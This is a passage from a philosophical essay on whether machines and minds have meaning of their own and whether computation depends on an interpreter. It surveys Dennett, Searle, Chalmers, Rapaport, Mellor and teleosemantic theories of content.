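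Now suppose someone takes the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish quarters from quarter-balboas dated 1966 to 1984. When a customer inserts one of these quarter-balboas, the machine goes into the same physical state as before. Dennett says that if the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the state now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and an American quarter counts as a slug. If the machine arrived by accident, its state means nothing on that first occasion, but it will acquire the new meaning, without any internal change, once somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

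Searle could accept all this, because he thinks the machine has only derived meaning. Dennett says people have only derived meaning too. He imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet with no horses but with "schmorses", which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, is he wrongly thinking it is a horse, or rightly thinking it is a schmorse? Many philosophers believe there must be a fact about what he is thinking, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks the meaning of Jones's thought, like that of state Q, depends on circumstances and history, which may not settle the question.

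To defend the comparison, Dennett supposes that you want to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger for four centuries. The robot has to make its own plans and bargain with rival robots, and it may eventually take up projects that harm you. Those who deny that artefacts can have meaning of their own hold that all the robot's meaning derives from you. But biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe our bodies as machines that natural selection has designed to preserve genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's meaning is derived, so is ours. Natural selection had no thoughts we could consult, so if two accounts of what it selected a state for are equally good, neither is the true one.

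Dennett's argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that something made by a designer can't have meaning of its own. But it doesn't show that human meaning depends on interpreters. The franchise-holder wants quarter-balboas, while natural selection doesn't want or interpret anything, so the meaning we get from it isn't derived in Searle's sense. The argument instead challenges the belief that our thoughts always have precise meanings that we are in a privileged position to know.

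The example also shows that predictive success alone can't determine what a state is about. We predict the same behaviour whether we say the machine takes a coin for a quarter or for a quarter-balboa. Dennett chooses between these descriptions by asking what someone selected the machine to do. His strategy allows this because it starts from a thing's situation and purpose, but the purpose then needs its own explanation.

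### The thermostat

Dennett is willing to say that the thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, but he calls it about as degenerate a case of belief as could hold anyone's attention. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other parts, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it "believes" that something or other is too high or too low.

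Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. It buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything but heating a room, and harder to find another interpretation that fits. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, and Dennett says the device then has beliefs about heat and about this room.

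Dennett and Harnad both want a machine to have many causal links with its surroundings, so neither gives much support to the claim that the right program would understand even if it were cut off from the world. But Dennett thinks a device comes to have beliefs about particular things as the possible interpretations of it narrow. Harnad says that even proving a symbol system had only one possible interpretation wouldn't matter, because the interpretation would still come from outside the system.

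In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes drawing a firmer line with what he calls a unity condition. The condition is that we should explain a range of behaviour by beliefs and goals only if no single mechanism already explains all of it. One simple mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. A dog that wants its dinner may whine, scratch at a cupboard or fetch its bowl, and the goal is what these actions have in common. The condition excludes the thermostat without excluding every machine, though it might be hard to say what counts as a single mechanism in a computer.

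Harnad would still say that the improved thermostat may feel no cold. Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, doubts that feeling is an extra ingredient added to sensitivity to one's surroundings. He also warns against trusting first impressions. Cog was a humanoid robot whose camera eyes followed anyone who came into the room, which unsettled even people who knew that the eyes couldn't yet see. Dennett accepts that we can easily attribute a mind to a machine that has none, but he would correct the mistake by studying what the robot can do, and Harnad doesn't think that this could settle the matter.

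### Helen Keller at the well-house

William Rapaport thinks a machine could understand language without the links to the world that Harnad asks for. In *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (2018), he defends his theory of *syntactic semantics*, according to which a mind has direct access only to its internal representations and understands one set of them in terms of another set it already understands. This cannot go on forever, so the mind must understand some representations only through their relations to the rest of the system.

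Rapaport's main example is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. At the well-house, her teacher Anne Sullivan let water run over one of Keller's hands while finger-spelling "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Keller later wrote that she knew then that the word meant the "cool something" flowing over her hand. Rapaport points out that the water and the word each caused certain neurons to fire, but neither entered her brain. She came to understand one pattern of firing in terms of the other.

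He puts this in terms of sets. Let SYN contain her representations of finger-spelled words, and SEM her representations of things such as water. The relation that pairs words with their meanings belongs to neither set, so it looks as though semantics must be something over and above syntax. But both sets are in the same brain, so we can combine them:

U = SYN ∪ SEM.

The pairing is now a relation among members of U. Rapaport counts all relations among the members of a set as its syntax, so semantics has become part of the syntax of U. He concludes that a computer could come to understand language as Keller did, by relating some of its symbols to others.

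Cem Bozşahin objected that if Keller had been in a Chinese room, she couldn't have known which hand was receiving the word and which the meaning. Rapaport agrees that both would have been only symbols to her, but says they would have played different roles. The roles can even be reversed. Rapaport grew up in New York City and knew the word "rabbit" and pictures of rabbits long before he saw a real one.

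He also describes a program that works out unfamiliar words from their context. Its input was a passage adapted from Malory in which a white "brachet" bites a hart, a knight picks it up and rides off with it, a lady tells King Arthur that it is hers, and it bays. The program already had some background information, including that only hounds bay and that only small things can be picked up and carried. It concluded that a brachet is a small, white, valuable hound that can bite, bay and hunt. The Oxford English Dictionary defines it as a hound that hunts by scent. So a system can work out much of a new word's meaning from its relations to other symbols. But the program relied on information its programmers had supplied about hounds, and Harnad would ask how "hound" got its meaning.

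### What Rapaport leaves out

Rapaport gives a plausible account of how Keller connected a word with a sensation. It is less clear that he has explained how the word refers to water. Combining sets doesn't explain this, since any sets can be combined. If SEM contained rivers and puddles instead of neuron firings, the relation between words and water would count as part of the syntax of the combined set, U, but nobody would say that a computer had that relation just by manipulating symbols. His argument depends on both sets being inside the system, but water is outside it.

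He admits that real water caused Keller's neurons to fire, but doesn't think understanding language requires this link, because the system has no access to it. That is a weak reason, because a photograph of one identical twin is still a photograph of that twin even if nothing in it shows which twin it is. Similarly, Keller's word may refer to water because of how she learned it, even if she could never inspect the link between the word and water. Her case fits Harnad's theory at least as well, because she learned the word by touching water.

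Rapaport could accept this and distinguish understanding from reference. He would then have an account of how a system organises and uses its representations, which is part of understanding. He cites Fodor's example of one computer that plays chess and another that uses the same algorithm to simulate the Six-Day War. Rapaport says that only the algorithm is relevant to the computer, not what people use it to accomplish. But someone who understands a report about tanks knows that it isn't about bishops, and relations that are the same in both computers can't explain that knowledge.

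## Whether computation itself depends on an interpreter

Harnad and Rapaport disagree about how a computer's symbols could mean anything to it, but both assume that it has symbols. Searle assumed this too when he used the Chinese room to argue that syntax doesn't provide meaning. In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he called that assumption a mistake. He argued that physics doesn't provide syntax, so a device computes only because somebody treats its physical states as symbols.

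### Searle's wall

Searle starts from Turing's definition, on which a computer writes and erases 0s and 1s. Anyone who opens a laptop finds no numerals, only voltages that engineers have decided to count as 0 or 1. Other materials would do as well, and Searle collects his opponents' proposals for computers made of water pipes, of pigeons trained to peck, and of cats, mice and cheese. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but nobody proposes making one from pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. According to Searle, a computer only needs states that we can label 0 and 1. His argument then runs:

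1. Computation is, by definition, the manipulation of symbols.
2. Being a symbol is not a physical feature, as having a certain mass is.
3. So a thing's states are symbols only relative to someone who treats them as symbols.
4. So nothing computes just because of its physics, and nobody could discover that the brain does.

Searle compares computers to chairs. Explorers might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it doesn't function as one until somebody sits on it or regards it as a seat. Similarly, a neuroscientist might find events in the brain that match the steps of a text editor, but in Searle's view this wouldn't make the brain a computer running that editor. He thinks the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, like the claim that the brain is an abacus, so he doesn't call it false.

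Searle also claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. The philosopher John Preston treats this as a separate argument, and Searle himself puts less weight on it. Searle thinks that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that symbols would still depend on an observer.

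### A stone that runs a program

Putnam did more than anyone in the 1960s to establish the computational view of the mind, but he later offered a proof that seemed to refute it, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof and replies to it.

A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table that specifies which state follows which. The simplest kind takes no inputs. Suppose one has only two states, A and B, and each follows the other.

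Now watch a stone for four minutes. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s1 cover all the states it passes through in the first minute, s2 those in the second, and so on. Then define A as s1-or-s3 and B as s2-or-s4:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the stone | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
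| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B |

Under this mapping, the stone has "run" the program. With other groupings, it runs any other inputless automaton, as does almost any other object. If running the right program of this kind were enough to have a mind, the stone would have one.

Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1-or-s3" isn't a real state of the stone, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude it.

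### One circuit, two functions

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use a different example, which they credit to Spencer and colleagues. A circuit has two input wires and one output wire, and its output is high (5 volts) only when both inputs are high. What it computes depends on which voltage we call 1:

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
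| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

On the first reading, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. On the second, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, which is OR. Nothing about the circuit favours either reading.

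The same thing happens with larger circuits. If you swap the labels 0 and 1 on every wire of an adder that handles four-digit binary numbers and drops anything carried past the fourth digit, it computes the sum plus one instead of the sum. To enter 2 and 3 (0010 and 0011) under the new labels, you apply the voltages that used to stand for 13 and 12. The circuit outputs the voltages that used to stand for 9 (25 minus the dropped 16), which now stand for 0110, or 6. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer consistent readings remain as a system gets more complex, but they think the choice of labels always helps determine what it computes.

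### What the stone would have done

Chalmers objects that the stone only happened to go through the right sequence. To run the program, it must go into B whenever it is in A, however it got there. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the stone would have cooled and entered a state that the mapping assigns to neither letter. An automaton may also have rules that don't come up on a given run. If its table takes C to D, the stone must be such that it would go into D if it were in C.

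Chalmers admits that this is easy to get around. Suppose the stone contains a clock (any part that goes through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it) and a dial (any part that stays where you set it). With the dial at 1, the stone reliably goes through one sequence of combined states, which we can map onto A and B as before. With the dial at 2, it goes through another sequence, which we can map onto states that don't come up on the first run, such as C and D. So an object with a clock and a dial does run every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state has only one possible successor. A videotape of someone's life also goes through a fixed sequence, but the person would have reacted differently if something else had happened.

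He therefore turns to automata with inputs and outputs, whose rules have the same form as those in Melnyk's account of a program. A physical system implements such an automaton only if it would make the right transition for every pair of input and state, including pairs that never occur. The stone fails this test because the clock in it keeps ticking whatever anyone does to it.

A device can still count as running a program without doing the program's calculations. Suppose a program works out whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A device that outputs 0 without calculating anything has the same outputs. If it also has a dial and keeps a log of its inputs, we can map each possible log to the state the prime-testing program would have reached by then, so the device counts as running that program. To prevent this, Chalmers divides the automaton's states into parts. Each part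 must correspond to a separate region of the device and change as the rules require for every combination of the others. To meet this requirement without doing the calculations, the device would have to record the whole previous state in every region. With just three regions, the records would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer within a hundred steps, so nobody could build the device. Chalmers still thinks the definition should exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition.

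In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers that any open system at least goes through the same steps as an automaton on one particular run. Chalmers himself mentions a related worry of Tim Maudlin's. If someone blocked a connection in a part of the brain that was idle at the time, this would change what the person would have done with other inputs, but it is hard to believe that it alone would change what she was experiencing. The worry is serious for theories of consciousness but matters much less for understanding, which is partly an ability and so depends partly on what someone would have done with other inputs. A pupil who writes "12" under "7 + 5" understands addition only if she would have coped with other sums.

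Chalmers's conditions rule out the computations attributed to the stone, and almost certainly those attributed to Searle's wall, but they allow both readings of the AND/OR circuit, because each reading covers all four combinations of inputs, whether or not they ever occur. Chalmers accepts that a system can implement several automata at once. An observer can choose which of them to describe, but the system implements all of them regardless of that choice.

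That answer has an awkward consequence if implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. Oron Shagrir argues that theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement different complex automata at once, so it might have several minds. Chalmers already accepts something like this for a powerful computer running two AI programs. It is harder to accept if the two automata come from grouping the same events in different ways.

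### Computing as the job of a mechanism

Gualtiero Piccinini tries to define computing without mentioning meaning. On his 2015 account, as Ma and Kanai (2026) summarise it in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform certain states according to rules. The rules depend on differences between the states, not on what the states are made of, so water pipes could qualify as well as transistors. The mechanism's parts count as parts of a computer because of what they do in it.

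On this account the stone doesn't compute, because it has no parts organised to transform As and Bs. Its apparent computation comes entirely from the mapping. The circuit does compute, since it has parts that respond differently to high and low voltages, and it would still do so if nobody had ever heard of 0 and 1. But Piccinini agrees that the labels "0" and "1" are arbitrary. The circuit outputs a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise, and his account gives no reason to call this AND rather than OR.

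The mechanism does determine which voltages count as the same digit. Imagine a gate with three levels that produces high from two highs, low from two lows, and medium from anything else. If high means 1 and medium counts as the same digit as low, the gate computes AND. If medium counts as the same digit as high, it computes OR. The two readings group the voltages differently, so they differ in more than the names they give the digits. If the gate's output goes to a lock that opens only on high, medium and low are the same digit in that machine, because the lock responds to them in the same way. If the lock also opened on medium, medium and high would be the same digit instead.

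The original two-level circuit leaves no such question open. If its inputs are connected to two keys and its output to a bank vault that opens on high, one engineer can say the vault opens only if both keys are turned, and another can say it stays shut if at least one key is not turned. The first is using AND and the second OR, but they agree about everything the vault will do. The labels in this example therefore depend on us, but the example doesn't show that the vault's behaviour, or the circuit's part in it, also depends on us.

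Searle considered the reply that 0s and 1s are just shorthand, and that what matters is the physical states and the transitions between them. He answered that a physical state is computational only relative to a role that somebody assigns it. But that is the claim in dispute, and he supports it mainly by appealing to the definition of computation as symbol manipulation. If we can define computation by what a mechanism does, his conclusion doesn't follow.

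Searle's example of chairs suggests that functions depend on observers, and a vault's circuit did get its job from its designers. Yet Searle himself says it is a matter of fact that hearts *intrinsically* pump blood. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski grounds the functions of evolved mechanisms in natural selection, which doesn't depend on users. Bishop and Nasuto concede that an evolutionary history narrows the range of suitable descriptions, but object that it still doesn't determine what counts as an input, an output or a state. They cite the AND/OR circuit as proof, but that example is too weak because it changes only the names. A three-level gate connected to two locks that respond to different voltages would support their objection better. Even then, it is natural to say that the gate does one job for each lock, and that both are facts about the machine.

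### The mapmaker

The dispute revived in March 2026, when Lerchner argued in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description". Physical processes are continuous, he argues, and only an agent with experiences can divide them into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that computation depends on experience and can't produce it. Bishop and Nasuto defend this conclusion but say that others, including Searle and themselves, made the main points before him. They add that what happens inside a system matters to that system only if it has a metabolism and keeps itself alive.

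Ma and Kanai are the most thorough critics. Like Lerchner, they write about consciousness, but the premise about computation is the one Searle used. In Lerchner's example, someone could read a voltage that rises and falls over time as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock prices. Ma and Kanai agree that nothing in the voltage makes one reading correct. But changing the reading doesn't change what the device will do next, whereas intervening on the device does.

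They illustrate this with a small network whose units influence one another until it settles into one of several stored patterns. Renaming the units doesn't change the patterns. If you disturb one unit, the network may correct the error or settle into a different pattern. A lookup table could give the same answers to the same inputs, but disturbing its internal parts would have quite different effects. An experimenter can therefore find out which kind of organisation a device has by disturbing it, whatever she calls its states.

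Lerchner would reply that the experimenter has already acted as a mapmaker by deciding what counts as a unit and what counts as disturbing one. Ma and Kanai admit that scientists have to choose a system's boundaries and variables, and that nothing inside the system determines that choice. But the choice can be wrong. If a biologist divides a brain area into units that don't affect one another as she predicted, her experiments will fail, whereas no experiment could fail because somebody called high voltage 0. This seems right, and it applies equally to physics and physiology, since nobody infers from a physiologist's choice of variables that digestion needs an observer.

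### What follows for each side

If Searle and Lerchner are right that nothing computes without an interpreter, then computation can't explain how interpreters come to exist. Searle makes this point using David Marr's theory of vision, in which the brain computes a three-dimensional description of a scene from the image on the retina. Searle asks who reads the description. If a reader inside the head does, her ability to read needs explaining too, and if that ability consists in more computation, the new computation needs another reader.

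Dennett answered worries about readers in the head by dividing their work among simpler and simpler readers. A computer can multiply six by eight by repeated addition, and add by following a routine for binary digits. At the lowest level, it only flips switches, which takes no intelligence. Searle replies that someone still has to treat the switches' positions as 0s and 1s. A computer's user can do this, but a brain has no user. His reply works only if the switches have to count as 0s and 1s for the brain to compute. On Piccinini's account, they only need to affect one another in the right way.

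Even if Searle's reply works, it doesn't show that computers can't understand anything. Lerchner says that his own argument doesn't depend on biology, and that if an artificial system were ever conscious, its physical constitution would be the reason. The same could be true of understanding. Searle's argument would refute the claim that running the right program is sufficient for understanding, since a machine that understood would not do so because of its program.

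The alternative is that computation needs no interpreter. This preserves the claim that brains and laptops really compute, but it supports the sufficiency claim less than its defenders might hope. Piccinini makes computation independent of observers by defining it without reference to meaning, so we can know that a device computes without knowing what its states stand for. Bishop and Nasuto go too far when they say there is no fact about what a program is doing apart from how people use it, since we can find out what its steps are. But the steps alone don't determine what the program is about, as Fodor's example of the chess program and the war simulation showed. In *Computational Reflections*, Smith writes that without interpretation we could say only that computers rearrange enormously complex inner states, not that they add, schedule staff or translate English into Japanese.

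Boden's proposal to treat computation as intentional doesn't help, because it assumes the meaning that needs explaining. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) accepts that a system could compute without meaning anything. It adds that whatever process might give the system meaning can't involve the system's own desires, beliefs or attention, since these are already about things, so a machine can't begin by deciding what its symbols will stand for.

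None of this proves that computation can't produce meaning. The causal organisation that a program requires might be enough, though the definition of computation doesn't guarantee it. Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the story. The harder half is the claim that minds arise from causal organisation, which he considers neither implausible nor obvious. He also uses his account to defend the systems reply to the Chinese room. With the man's help, the marks on the paper affect one another according to the program, and they would have done so differently if the questions had been different. This organisation is distinct from that of the man's brain, so Chalmers expects a second mind in the room. The organisation exists regardless of who observes it, but whether it produces a mind depends on whether minds arise from causal organisation.

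## What kind of reader a representation needs

Chalmers can say that a machine runs a program without saying whether its states stand for anything, but Boden defines computation as drawing inferences from representations, so she needs an account of what makes a state a representation. In Boden and Mellor's 1984 exchange, the Cambridge philosopher Hugh Mellor accepts her definition and concludes that seeing could be computation in that sense, but that wanting, fearing and acting could not.

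### Mellor's rainbow

Mellor sees a rainbow and infers that it is raining. This is a clear case of computation by Boden's definition, because he draws one belief from another. Such beliefs don't have to be conscious. When he wants water, he opens a tap because he believes that water flows only through open taps, but he doesn't think of this every time.

Marr's theory of vision applies the same idea to the events that lead up to seeing the rainbow. Cells in the retina respond to a pattern of light intensities, and the visual system transforms their response in stages until the person has a belief about what is out there. If these stages are inferences, they must start from representations, and Mellor asks what could make the retina's response one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

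1. A state is a belief only if it combines with desires to cause what the believer does.
2. The retina's response to light has its effects without combining with any desire.
3. So the retina has no beliefs.
4. The person has no beliefs about light intensities on her retina either.
5. So if the retina's response represents the light, it does so without being a belief.
6. Something that isn't a belief can still represent if people made it, or evolution shaped it, to produce beliefs.
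7. Evolution shaped the retina's response and the later stages of vision to produce beliefs.
8. So the retina's response can represent the light, and the later stages can be computations.

Mellor relies mainly on the first premise to deny that the retina has beliefs. A woman who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but not if she wants to get wet. Neither the belief nor the desire would make her do anything by itself. A retinal response produces its output without any desire, so Mellor thinks that calling it a belief either adds nothing or misdescribes how it works. He doesn't think that being unconscious or unable to talk rules out having beliefs. Nor does being part of a believer, since firms and trade unions get their beliefs from members who have beliefs too.

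He supports the fourth premise with his own case. Before he read Marr, he didn't have the concept of an array of light intensities, and learning it didn't improve his eyesight. He thinks beliefs belong to whole people. Events in his brain make him believe that it is raining, but they are not his change of belief, just as the opening of a car's carburettor is not the car's acceleration. Boden used a similar point against Searle when she said that people, not brains, see bean sprouts.

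### Bubbles and thermometers

Mellor still has to explain how something could represent without being a belief. It isn't enough for one thing to vary with another. A gas bubble swells as it warms, but its volume doesn't represent its temperature. Nor is it enough that we can compute one thing from another. A physicist can calculate a bubble's surface area from its volume, but nobody thinks the bubble does the calculation.

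In a 1980 paper on biology, Boden suggested that what a representation stands for should depend on its context and not on what it is made of. Mellor replies that bubbles meet these criteria, so if the criteria made biology cognitive, they would make physics cognitive too. The temperature at which a bubble reaches a certain volume depends on the amount of gas in it and the pressure outside, not on which gas it is.

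The fluid in a thermometer swells as it warms, and according to Mellor its volume represents the temperature because people use thermometers to form beliefs about temperature. Sentences likewise represent because we use them to give one another beliefs and other attitudes. Convention plays a large part in language but a much smaller one in photographs, so it can't be essential to representation. A representation also needn't stand for the same thing as the belief it produces. For example, a still photograph of a runner shows how she looked from one spot, but we infer from it that she was running.

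This account works well for thermometers, but it ties representation to belief even where belief seems irrelevant. Suppose an engineer fits a bubble under a switch so that it turns off a heater when it swells. On a mountain, where the air pressure is lower, the bubble swells too soon and turns off the heater while the room is still cold. It is natural to call this an error about the temperature. But by Mellor's condition the bubble represents nothing until somebody adds a scale and starts reading it, because the device works without giving anyone a belief.

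### Where inference stops

Mellor thinks Marr's theory makes perfect sense and may be true, but he denies that the rest of psychology could follow the same pattern. A pain has no content that could be true or false, so it can't be a premise or a conclusion. Other states do have contents, but the contents don't distinguish them. Someone can believe, hope or fear that it is raining, and the representation is the same each time. If her fear turns into a belief, the representation doesn't change, so by Boden's definition she has computed nothing.

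Inference also works differently for different attitudes. A man who believes that his boss is coming to dinner and there is no wine can infer that his boss is coming, but a man who fears that his boss is coming and there is no wine may fear only the lack of wine. Good inferences lead from truths to truths, and Mellor thinks that only belief aims solely at truth. If one fear leads a man to another, he has no reason to want the second to come true whenever the first does, and he will do what he can to prevent it.

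Mellor says the same about action. The woman takes her umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will keep her dry. If she had dreaded staying dry, the same two contents would have led her to leave it behind. We may be able to compute what she will do from her beliefs and desires, but that doesn't show that she computes it herself, since we can also compute the area of a bubble.

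Mellor is right that drawing inferences from contents doesn't turn any of them into a desire. But that is a limit of Boden's definition, and ordinary programs do more than it covers. SHRDLU stored both facts and goals. It moved the red cube when it stored a description of the cube on the blue block as a goal, but the same description stored as a fact would have given it nothing to do. Mellor could reply that the distinction between facts and goals adds something to the theory of inference, and he does say that computational psychology would have to borrow an account of the attitudes from elsewhere. But that account could still be true of a computer. He defines attitudes by what causes them, how they interact and what they make someone do, and a program can give its states at least some roles of this kind.

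### The regress of interpreters

Thermometers and sentences represent, on Mellor's account, because of the beliefs they produce. Beliefs must then get their content in some other way. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains why with the sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris". English speakers understand the sentence by associating it with a thought that Elvis once visited Paris. If we then say that this thought is about Elvis because something interprets it, we run into a regress:

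1. A mark or state stands for something only if something interprets it.
2. To interpret it is to form another state that stands for the same thing.
3. So the other state must have an interpretation as well, and so on without end.

Stopping the regress requires rejecting one of the first two premises. Mellor rejects the first for beliefs. Their causes and effects fix part of their content, and he looks for the rest in the conditions under which actions succeed. The woman takes her umbrella whether or not it is raining, so the effects of her belief can't by themselves make it a belief about rain. But taking the umbrella can be the reason she stays dry only if it is raining.

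The best-known attack on the second premise is in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, insisting that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can reword the rule, but the pupil could interpret the new wording just as oddly. If grasping a rule always meant interpreting it, any sequence could be made to fit the rule, and nobody could follow it or break it. Wittgenstein concludes in section 201 that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that people show it by what they do when they follow or break the rule.

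The essay *The Paradox in PU § 201* reads Wittgenstein as attacking the idea that understanding always involves interpretation. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, argues that the section undermines itself, so we shouldn't read it as opposing any definite theory of rule-following. The regress is a problem on either reading, and it also affects the interpretation requirement. By "interpretation" Wittgenstein means replacing one expression of a rule with another, which is narrower than making sense of something. A nurse who hears a doctor ask "Is the patient eating?" usually grasps what the doctor means without putting it into other words. So someone can still require a subject who makes sense of representations, as long as making sense of them doesn't always mean producing more representations.

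But we can't just replace interpretation with action, because the pupil who writes 1004 is acting too. Something has to make his response wrong. Wittgenstein looks for it in shared customs and training. That may be right for arithmetic and road signs, but it doesn't obviously help with the retina.

Dennett avoids the regress in another way, by dividing an inner reader's work among simpler and simpler readers. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he quotes his 1978 version, in which the simplest readers only pick the larger of two numbers and are functionaries "who can be replaced by a machine". Mellor disagrees about what follows from this, because he thinks the parts of a person have no attitudes.

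The proposal shows how the ability to use signs could arise from parts that lack it, so the head doesn't need a clever reader inside it. The proposal doesn't explain what the signs are about, because a part that picks the larger of two numerals works the same way whether they stand for prices or temperatures.

### A conscious subject

Many philosophers stop the regress with consciousness. According to theories of *phenomenal intentionality*, some states are about things because of what it is like to be in them. On these theories, when you look at a tree, your experience already presents a tree to you, and nobody has to interpret the experience. Some proponents say the same about thoughts, such as the thought that the stock market has fallen. Papineau rejects these theories but calls them the dominant tradition in the history of philosophy, and he cites a 2013 collection edited by Uriah Kriegel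 for modern defences.

This view gives the simplest answer to whom a representation means something to. Papineau objects that a state with exactly the same conscious character could have represented something else, or nothing. Dennett's example of Jones on the planet of schmorses supports the first possibility. A schmorse looks just like a horse, and if Jones had grown up among schmorses, it would be natural to say that the same experience made him think of them. But a defender of the view can accept that Jones's surroundings determine which animal he is thinking about, and still hold that his experience presents something brown and four-legged in front of him. An identical experience that presented nothing is much harder to imagine, and Papineau leaves his arguments for that possibility to another work.

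Unconscious states are a more serious difficulty. Mellor's belief about taps guides what he does when he isn't thinking of it. A defender can say that it counts as a belief because it would produce a conscious thought if someone asked Mellor about taps. This reply doesn't work for the early stages of vision, which never become conscious and which most people couldn't describe. If Marr is right that these stages represent edges and surfaces, consciousness doesn't give them their content, unless it does so indirectly through the experiences they produce.

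### A mechanism that uses the state

*Teleosemantic* theories reject the second premise of the regress. They hold that a state's content depends on what it was selected or trained to do. Papineau illustrates them with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's terms, the monkey that calls is the *producer* of the representation, and the monkeys that respond are its *consumers*. The eagle call means "eagle" because looking up is the right thing to do when an eagle is near. It would mean this even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

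Papineau thinks the same can happen inside a single animal, with its visual system as the producer and the system that controls its movements as the consumer. In general, suppose that a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and that its biological job is to bring about a result E. Then R represents C, the condition under which

B brings about E.

The consumer interprets R by acting in a way that suits C. It doesn't need a further thought about C, so there is no regress.

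The consumer's function provides a standard of correctness, which action alone does not. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines a thing's function by its history rather than by what it can do now. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a damaged heart that can't pump still has that function. Millikan's account of mistakes depends on things keeping functions they fail to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a woman, Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. Her belief can be wrong if it has a function that depends on cats, because it can fail to perform that function. If a belief instead represented whatever caused it, hers would mean "a cat or a small fox", and she could never be wrong.

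Critics sometimes object that evolution rewards success, not truth. For example, vervet monkeys might be so cautious that nearly all their eagle calls are false alarms. Papineau replies that false alarms are merely a drawback of the call, which has helped the monkeys survive only when there was an eagle. Similarly, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though most sperm never do.

### The frog and the pellet

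Some frogs flick out their tongues at almost anything small and dark that moves past at the right speed. Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* describes how a frog swallows BBs, the small pellets that air guns fire, when experimenters flick them in front of it. According to teleosemantics, the signal from the frog's eye is then in error, because the frog's ancestors survived by using such signals to find food, and pellets don't nourish a frog.

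Jerry Fodor objects that natural selection doesn't settle what the signal means. As long as there were no pellets, a signal meaning "food" and one meaning "food or pellet" would have made frogs flick their tongues on the same occasions. Papineau replies that what the signal means depends on what makes the behaviour succeed, not on what sets it off, and swallowing a pellet doesn't benefit the frog. But catching an insect benefits the frog only if it swallows and digests the insect, so the signal might equally mean "stomach filler" or "source of nutrients".

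To choose between these, Papineau looks for the job specific to one part of the animal. A heart that pumps is doing its job even if the lungs have failed and the blood carries no oxygen. Similarly, the system that aims the tongue has done its job once it has caught the insect, so Papineau thinks the signal means that there is a flying insect in a certain direction. Millikan thinks it means "frog food". Karen Neander argued in 1995 that it means "small, dark thing". If she is right, the frog makes no mistake about the pellet.

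Allen doubts that we can settle this by reflection. The frog doesn't use its signal in any reasoning where a word like "or" would play a role, and English phrases may make distinctions that don't correspond to anything in the frog. He would judge theories of content by how well they serve the sciences that use them. This seems sensible for frogs, though it weakens the claim that their history fixes exactly what their signals mean.

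Paul Pietroski's invented creatures, the kimu, illustrate how much a consumer's needs can differ from what an animal's senses detect. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red and move towards it. They climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise, and so avoid the predators that hunt in the valley. Pietroski thinks their new state clearly represents red. But on a theory where only successful outcomes determine content, it represents the absence of predators. Papineau replies that this second reading is reasonable if the state only takes the kimu uphill. If they also used it to find apples and avoid blood, redness would be what all these uses had in common, and the state would represent red. So a state with many uses can have a more definite content than one with a single use, much as additions to Dennett's thermostat left fewer ways to interpret it.

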